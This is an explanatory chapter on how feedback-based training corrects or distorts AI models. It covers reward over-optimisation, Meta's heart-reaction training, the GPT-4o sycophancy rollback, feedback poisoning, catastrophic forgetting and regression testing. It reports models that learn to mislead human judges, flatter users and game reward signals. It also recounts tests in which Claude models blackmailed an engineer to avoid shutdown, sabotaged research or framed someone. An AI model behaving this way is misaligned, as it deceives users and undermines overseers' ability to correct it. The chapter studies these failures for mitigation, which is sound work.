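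A 2024 experiment showed that training can make this problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge computer programs and answers to questions about long texts. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs. The models are now old, and the judges might have found more errors with more time. But users of a real product may well spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

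The experiment also shows why asking several people the same question may not help. If each of three judges has an independent 20% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority will accept it about 10% of the time. If the answer is persuasive enough that each has a 65% chance, a majority will accept it about 72% of the time, which is worse than asking one judge.

AI systems can help people judge which answer to a question is right. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judge hadn't read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had some facts they could rely on. Judges may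 have fewer such facts in a debate about whether a new drug is safe.

More recent evidence suggests that AI judges may be weakest on the errors where people most need help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their larger model judge pairs of answers in which only one had fixed a planted error. It chose the right answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. A person who relied on it would therefore have received less reliable advice on the errors it had trouble finding.

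Assistance may work better when it gives people something they can check. If the Air Canada chatbot had shown the relevant sentence of the airline's policy beside its answer, Moffatt might have noticed the contradiction without knowing the airline's rules. An expert would still have to judge cases where the policy itself is unclear, so a developer could send those to the fares specialist and leave the simpler comparisons to customers.

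### Feedback in bad faith

Some people deliberately give false feedback. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users led it to post racist and other offensive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Tay is an early example of why developers became reluctant to let chatbots learn directly from the public.

Users can still manipulate a model when its developer collects feedback first and trains later. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Almog Hilel and colleagues showed that a single user's votes could change what a model told other people once the developer had trained on those votes. The effects included false facts and insecure code. This was a research demonstration, and a company that filters its feedback would be harder to manipulate.

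One defence is to limit how much any account can influence training. Suppose 8,000 honest customers each vote once for the correct answer to a refund question, while 20 accounts each vote 500 times for a false one. The false answer wins 10,000 votes to 8,000. If the company counts at most one vote per account, the false answer loses 8,000 to 20. Someone could open more accounts, so the company may also want to give less weight to new ones and look for groups that vote suspiciously alike.

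A developer can also have trusted reviewers check a random sample of the feedback before using it. If they find that many votes from one source favour false answers, the developer can exclude that source. Tests of the updated model should include facts and behaviour that the update wasn't supposed to change, because the model may have learned something harmful that is unrelated to the problem the developer was trying to fix. Keeping a record of which feedback went into each update makes it easier to remove bad examples and retrain the model.

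These defences can also exclude honest people. The first customer to report a rare error will disagree with almost everyone else, and so will an expert who rejects a popular but wrong answer. A filter that discards unusual votes would discard theirs. For factual claims, the company can avoid this by checking the report against the policy instead of counting how many people agree. One customer whose claim was rejected may then be enough to correct the refund rule, even if a thousand others gave the wrong answer a thumbs-up.

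## When approval and good behaviour come apart

A simulated shopper who politely thanked a model for a failed purchase gave it misleading feedback. But training can also go wrong when all the feedback is sincere. For example, an airline's chatbot might tell worried travellers that they will probably make their connection. They feel better, so they click thumbs-up. If the airline trains the chatbot on those clicks, the chatbot will learn to reassure travellers, including those who need to hurry to the gate.

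The fourth condition for a sound correction is that training rewards what people meant. Approval is a measurable proxy for helpfulness, but a reward model may wrongly predict what people will approve of, and people may approve of answers that aren't good for them. Collecting more ratings can improve the model's predictions, but it doesn't stop people from approving of bad answers.

### A score that rises while quality falls

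In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a policy against the smaller models.

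As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising. The true score rose at first and then fell, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured the distance $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and found that two formulas fitted the true score well. One is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other is for reinforcement learning:

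$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The number $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty for drift.) For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formula gives:

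| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from six, although the reward model would give the chosen answer a much higher score. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

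Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both vary equally and follow bell curves. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then be only 1 point better on average. Half of the apparent improvement is error, but true quality still rises. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy starts producing answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding extra length that no longer helps.

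Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted little better than chance. The simulated judge was right by definition, so the experiment measured only the harm from the reward models' wrong predictions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices can also differ from what they really want, but their curve doesn't include the effect of this difference.

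### What later work confirmed and changed

The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

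This fall in quality isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same amount to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring answer can't lower average quality, however many answers there are to choose from. Depending on which answers a reward model overrates, quality may also keep improving, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

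Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. If developers have $M$ comparisons and allow a KL divergence of $K$, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}.$$

Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further drift brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons about doubles $\log M$, from 6.4 to 12.6, and so about doubles the useful drift, but it raises the possible gain by only about 40%. Doubling the comparisons to 600,000 would raise the possible gain by less than 3%.

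In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, and about 95% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the curve with human preferences or by training a policy. If it also holds in those settings, a company that already has many ratings will gain little from collecting more of the same kind.

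### Meta's Love reactions

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a model to earn more hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. When the share of messages a new user marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds.

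The researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart, using a million messages, a tenth of which had received one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real reactions, so wrong predictions of approval were a fairly small problem.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training gave all three a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

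| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase means about 280 more per million messages. The 9.7% increase could plausibly be anything from 1% to 19%.

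Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer to that of the model trained most heavily on hearts about 56% of the time.

The goodbyes arose because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model learned this pattern, and the policy learned to say goodbye, although users had probably liked the conversation rather than the farewell. In one example, a heart-trained model answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight replied to one user's gibberish with repeated farewells. Both heart-trained versions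 also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. The version with the highest weight produced about 20,800 more messages with "bye" per million. If those messages received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. Meta could therefore have removed every needless goodbye and still had a more cheerful, less helpful model.

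### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI found a similar problem only after releasing its April 2025 GPT-4o update to everyone. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model also did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial measured approval, partly through the same kind of clicks that training now rewarded, so it was a poor test of whether approval was misleading. None of OpenAI's tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company decided that the positive results outweighed their doubts.

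The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After watching early use and user feedback over the weekend, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so it edited the standing instructions and restored the previous version.

This urgent repair was error handling by the developer in response to users' complaints. The restored model had learned nothing from those complaints. The new instructions changed later answers, so they count as teaching in the sense used here, but they were a stopgap while the developer restored the old version.

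OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, each of which had looked good alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

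### How preference training increases sycophancy

People seem to prefer flattering advice even when it harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, advice from a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so a thumbs-up for such a model would be sincere.

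Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used earlier for RLHF, where $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty, the best policy agrees more often than the reference model by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

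The covariance is positive if answers that agree with the user have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than answers that correct the user. Suppose a customer insists that claims are allowed after travel, and the bot agrees 20% of the time before training. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one and $\beta$ is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, so the bot agrees 75% of the time. If the correcting answers score 0.5 higher instead, the same training reduces agreement to 2%.

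Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which users suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave agreement higher scores than correction on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

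They also suspect that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote a prompt rates the answers too, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. They didn't test this, but users of a deployed chatbot nearly always rate answers to their own prompts. A paid annotator who rates answers to someone else's question is less likely to share a mistake in it.

Preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pre-training to release, on multiple-choice questions. Even models with no post-training gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and they gave it more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.

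The models' tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objected came mostly from post-training. When a user replied only that they didn't think the answer was right, the pre-trained models usually kept it. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they had been least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been surest of. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency was strongest after fine-tuning on sample answers, and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

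In the newer OLMo 3, sycophancy appeared during preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that six alternatives to DPO produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO did. Removing up to 60,000 suspect comparisons had little effect, although the same filtering worked against other unwanted behaviours. Sycophancy can pass from the model that wrote the training answers to the model trained on them, even when the comparisons look neutral, so a developer can't count on removing it by deleting flattering examples.

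### Have newer models stopped flattering?

Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *RLHF Yes-Men Claims v3* (2026), a collection of evidence on the subject. OpenAI also reported substantial progress with GPT-5.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Gubailovsky's (Губайловский) *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more", November 2026) describes a Stanford study of 50 known quirks of language models. The researchers gave the prompts from the original papers to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but three, including sycophancy, had grown stronger. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude conversations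 about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, though the overall rate was lower.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because researchers use "sycophancy" for several kinds of behaviour. A model may have stopped praising bad business plans and still take the user's side in a family quarrel. The writer Sean Goedecke suggests that newer models may even flatter people by disagreeing with them, raising objections that are interesting enough to please but not threatening. He offers this as a warning, not a measured result, but a benchmark that counted only agreement would miss this kind of flattery.

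A model can also score low on such a test because it is more certain of its answers. Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes models much more certain, so a suggestion in the question changes fewer of their answers, even if it carries as much weight as before. This certainty also makes it harder for a user to correct a wrong answer.

### Why companies still want users' reactions

A company could train a model on feedback from paid annotators instead of users' reactions, but Han and colleagues object that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' goals and values. An annotator might reward a thorough answer when the user wanted one line to read on a phone. Annotators can also be swayed by flattery. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting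 for truthfulness.

Reactions to single answers can be nearly as informative as comparisons between answers. In a test with public data, Han and colleagues found that a reward model trained on answers individually rated good or bad was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on comparisons.

Users' reactions can also be used to test updates. Han and colleagues suggest blocking updates that the reward model expects to earn fewer hearts, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This optimises for predicted hearts less strongly than training a model to maximise them, though a company that always released the candidate with the most predicted hearts would slowly end up optimising for them too. Written complaints are harder to turn into a score, but they helped to expose GPT-4o's flattery within days.

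### Remedies

Combining a reward for hearts with other rewards helps only if the others carry enough weight. Suppose one answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, and another scores 0.8 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on hearts, the more helpful answer wins by 0.72 to 0.65. If the weight on hearts rises to 0.3, the other answer wins by 0.83 to 0.76. Meta's results followed this pattern, and OpenAI believes the signals it added weakened one that had worked. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding hearts only when an answer is already very helpful, so that cheerfulness can't make up for lost helpfulness.

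A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example of the insistent customer, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible. Their result is only theoretical, though earlier work did reduce sycophancy with a similar penalty. The method requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and a policy trained against that program may learn to agree in ways the program misses. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy the model started with.

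Limiting drift from the starting model reduces the damage from any misleading reward, but it also limits useful changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't give the policy a higher true score at the same distance from the starting model. They warn that other settings might give a different result.

Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements allows a policy to move further before quality falls. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains. If people sincerely prefer flattery, fresh judgements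 will only teach the new reward model to predict that preference better.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage answers that please people at first but disappoint them later. But long-term signals are hard to learn from, as Han and colleagues note, because whether someone returns next week may have little to do with any one answer. Training on return visits could also reward flattery, since participants in the 2025 experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic model.

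Written principles don't work by themselves either. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. But the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it didn't check for sycophancy, so the rule had little chance of preventing the problem. OpenAI has since said it would add such tests. A principle can also serve as a criterion for an AI judge during training, which avoids relying on what users enjoy but introduces the judge's own biases.

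OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the trial with users looks good. This policy would probably have stopped the April 2025 update, because some testers had noticed that something was wrong. But that is one case, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A company could find out by recording testers' doubts before every release and checking later which ones proved right.

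## Whether a correction spreads, lasts and leaves the rest intact

Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much ibuprofen to give for a fever, and the bot gives the dose for an adult. A pharmacist who reads the conversation writes a correction: "Do not give dosage advice without asking the patient's age." The correction is accurate and reaches the developer, and training rewards what the pharmacist meant. The fifth condition can still fail. It requires the bot to apply the correction to similar questions, keep applying it after later updates, and do everything else as well as before.

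### Too narrow or too broad

A correction can spread too little or too far, so the developer needs to test it on questions that call for different responses.

| Request after training | Right response | Fault if the bot gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen for a fever? | Ask the age | The bot hasn't learned the correction |
| The same question in French, or about cough syrup | Ask the age | Too narrow |
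| How much paracetamol for my six-year-old? | Answer, since the age is known | Too broad |
| How much fertiliser for a tomato plant? | Answer | Too broad |

How far the correction spreads depends partly on how much of its content is used in training. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks methods by this. Some methods train the model on the request, the full criticism and the revised answer, while others reduce the criticism to a single number. In a preference comparison, for instance, the answer that asks for the age may also be longer and end with advice to see a doctor, and training may strengthen those habits too.

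Even the pharmacist's full sentence doesn't make clear how widely the correction should apply. Under the test in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, the bot should ask for an unknown age by default, because any good answer to a dosage question would need the age. "Give the dose in millilitres" shouldn't become a default, because an answer in teaspoons could also be valid.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models apply written feedback where it doesn't belong. The researchers used 100 pieces of feedback, such as a request to answer Python questions with code alone. For each, GPT-4 wrote questions to which the feedback applied and others that only looked similar, such as one about C++ libraries. The researchers also added unrelated questions and tried six ways of changing a 7-billion-parameter model.

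| Method | Follows the feedback where it applies (higher is better) | Changes behaviour elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, and the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers, plus the model's old answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
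| DPO on revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| DPO on revised answers, plus the model's old answers elsewhere | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but it also changed many answers it should have left alone. This happened even though it included an instruction to use the feedback only where relevant. The last method had the best balance. It uses preference training to teach the new behaviour and ordinary fine-tuning to preserve the old. The pharmacy bot's developer would train it to prefer answers that ask for a missing age, and to reproduce its original answers about fertiliser and about patients whose age is given.

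The model is old, and newer ones probably follow conditional instructions more accurately. GPT-4 also did most of the scoring. But the experiment shows why a developer who tests only dosage questions could think a correction worked when the bot now asks every user's age, whatever their question.

### Teaching the reason as well as the action

Corrections that spread too little are dangerous when a fault can appear in unforeseen situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied such a fault. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in these tests the model acted on its own and used tools.

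Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the model always resisted the temptation to behave badly. Its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with instructions to think about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. These answers were more likely to explain why the model was behaving well, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

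But training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike the tests. After such training, a good test score no longer meant that the wider problem had gone.

Training worked better with another set of examples, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma but faces no temptation itself. About 3 million tokens of these examples reduced bad behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in the audits.

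The quality of the reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered more than their advice format. Claude had rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour.

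The pharmacist's correction might likewise spread further if the training answers explained that an adult's dose can harm a child. A model that learned this reason might also ask about weight or kidney disease, which the correction doesn't mention. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested medical advice. A model that tries to account for every possible harm could also ask too many questions before answering.

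OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with documents used in midtraining, the stage between pre-training and post-training. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents portrayed good or bad AIs. Differences in later training may explain some of the conflict with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic's later training rewarded good behaviour directly. The models and documents also differed.

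Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude trained other models to correct ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. The training improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. But Sonnet 4.5 also did well on the test its training had targeted, so models corrected this way need testing on cases unlike the benchmarks.

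### Why later training can undo a correction

Suppose a correction in March gets the bot to ask about age reliably, and in June the developer trains it to give shorter answers. The bot may stop asking, because the June training changes weights that the March correction relied on. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting, and the March correction could have damaged what the bot had learned earlier in the same way.

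The losses vary widely, from sharp declines in some models to almost no change in others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier results, including a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after several rounds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning followed by DPO led to a loss of about 2%. One group of researchers concluded that fine-tuning had mostly changed which task a model inferred from its prompt and had not erased its abilities. If so, developers might recover some lost behaviour without teaching it again from scratch. Repeated updates can also weaken the new skill itself, as in Kongsilp's year of nightly training.

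The training method affects how much a model forgets. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on one task at a time, then tested them on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the target task without noticeable losses on the others. Fine-tuning on the original model's correct answers caused significantly larger losses for a similar gain. Smaller training steps reduced these losses, but the model learned the new task less well.

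Most of this difference comes from using on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself produced. Training on these answers can improve the model by making it do more often what it already does occasionally. Fine-tuning on someone else's answers also teaches the model their wording and layout, which may have nothing to do with the correction.

Suppose the pharmacy bot gives a dose at once in 90% of cases, asks for the age in its own words in 9%, and asks in the pharmacist's words in 1%. Training could remove the first kind of answer and keep the other two in proportion, at 90% and 10%. The KL divergence from the old policy is then

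$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.09}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01}=\ln 10\approx 2.3.$$

If the bot instead learns to always use the pharmacist's words, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.01)\approx 4.6$, which is twice as large, even though the bot always asks for the age in both cases.

*RL's Razor* (2025) supports this explanation. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning even when both reached the same performance on the new task, and any training that favoured small changes to the policy reduced forgetting. Fine-tuning on an ideal distribution of answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

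*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to answer science questions. The model learned faster with fine-tuning, but this disrupted more of the internal circuits behind its earlier abilities. A developer with an urgent correction may therefore have to choose between a quick update and one that preserves more of those abilities.

### Ways to reduce forgetting

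Developers can get some of the benefit of on-policy data without full reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers before each pass through the data. Answers collected only once, from the original model, weren't enough. For the pharmacy bot, the developer could sample replies to dosage questions, keep those that correctly ask for an age, train on them and repeat. If the bot never asks for an age, a person has to write the first examples.

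Replay mixes old examples into the new training. The June update could include a few hundred dosage questions from March along with ordinary questions about opening hours. A company adapting another developer's model usually lacks the original training data, but it can have the model write substitutes before the update, as *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes. The old answers in the experiment by Stephan and colleagues served this purpose. Replay also preserves old mistakes, so someone has to remove examples that conflict with later corrections.

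A penalty on change discourages training from moving the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding a term to the new task's loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ was for the old tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and the loss on the new examples is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_i-1)^2$, which alone would move the weight to 1. With the penalty added, the total loss is lowest at $\theta_i = 1/(1+\lambda F_i)$. If $\lambda F_i$ is 0.1, the weight moves to 0.91, but if it is 9, the weight moves only to 0.1. A strong penalty protects old behaviour but can also keep the model from learning the correction.

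The KL penalty in RLHF limits how much the policy's answers change, rather than how much its weights change. In most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, removing the penalty had little effect on how much the model forgot, probably because on-policy training already kept the changes in its answers small.

If the correction is in a small adapter, such as the added weights in LoRA, the developer can switch the adapter off and get the old model back exactly. But while the adapter is on, it can affect answers to unrelated questions. Stephan and colleagues trained separate adapters for different pieces of feedback and added them together in pairs. The model followed each piece of feedback almost as well as it did with that adapter alone. They tested only ten pairs, so it is unclear what would happen with a hundred corrections, some of which conflict.

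### What a regression suite can miss

A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that a developer runs on every new version to check whether it has lost earlier good behaviour. After the ibuprofen error, the developer should add dosage questions to the suite, so that the June update can't undo the correction unnoticed. The suite also needs cases unrelated to the update. In Oh and colleagues' preference-training experiments, some models won more comparisons while losing over ten points on standard benchmarks.

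A suite can easily miss a small decline. Suppose the old version is right 90% of the time, and the developer tests each version on its own random sample of 1,000 cases. Even if the versions are equally good, their scores will differ by chance. The usual 95% margin for that difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{1000}+\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{1000}}\approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 percentage points. A fall from 90% to 88% is within the margin, so the developer can't tell it from bad luck. If the bot answers 100,000 questions a day, a real fall of that size means 2,000 more wrong answers daily. And a true drop of exactly 2.6 points would exceed the margin only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop, it would have to be about 4 points.

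Quadrupling the cases to 4,000 per version halves the margin of error. Giving both versions the same cases and counting the results that change usually takes less work. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the new version gets 20 wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 5 that the old one got wrong. The score falls by only 1.5 points, but if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 250 tests.

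An average score can also hide a complete failure on a small group. If 20 of the 1,000 cases concern children and the model gets all 20 wrong after the update, the overall score falls by at most 2 percentage points, while a separate score for children would fall to zero. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which groups and errors to score separately, and will have no separate score for any that nobody thought of.

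The suite becomes less useful if developers train on its cases or close copies, as happened with the blackmail tests. A pharmacy could hide some questions from the people who prepare training data and regularly add new ones from random audits.

### Releasing in stages and going back

Some faults appear only in real use. In a staged release, a developer first gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and compares it with the old version before releasing it more widely. If the update goes wrong, most users never encounter it.

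If a bot gets 100,000 questions a day, releasing a new version to 1% of traffic produces 7,000 answers in a week. If someone checked all of them and had an accurate error rate for the old version, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. But a company rarely knows which live answers are right. It can more easily monitor something software can count, such as how often the bot asks for an age before it gives a dose. A fall from 95% to 80% would be obvious within a day. However, this measure would not detect a bot that asks for the age and then ignores it.

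Rollback means returning to the earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The developer has to keep the old weights together with the instructions and software that worked with them. It also has to find the errors that the bad version left in stored data. If the bot saved wrong doses in the notes it keeps about users, the restored version may read and repeat them. If the bad version's conversations go into the next training set, the error can return in a later update.

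### How the law treats models that keep changing

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act regulates this kind of return path in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take measures against such feedback loops. For example, if hospital staff copied a model's recommended doses into patient records and the model later learned from those records, its own mistakes would look like evidence from doctors. Labelling the entries that came from the model would let the developer exclude them.

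Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a developer substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the developer specified in advance and documented in the first assessment.

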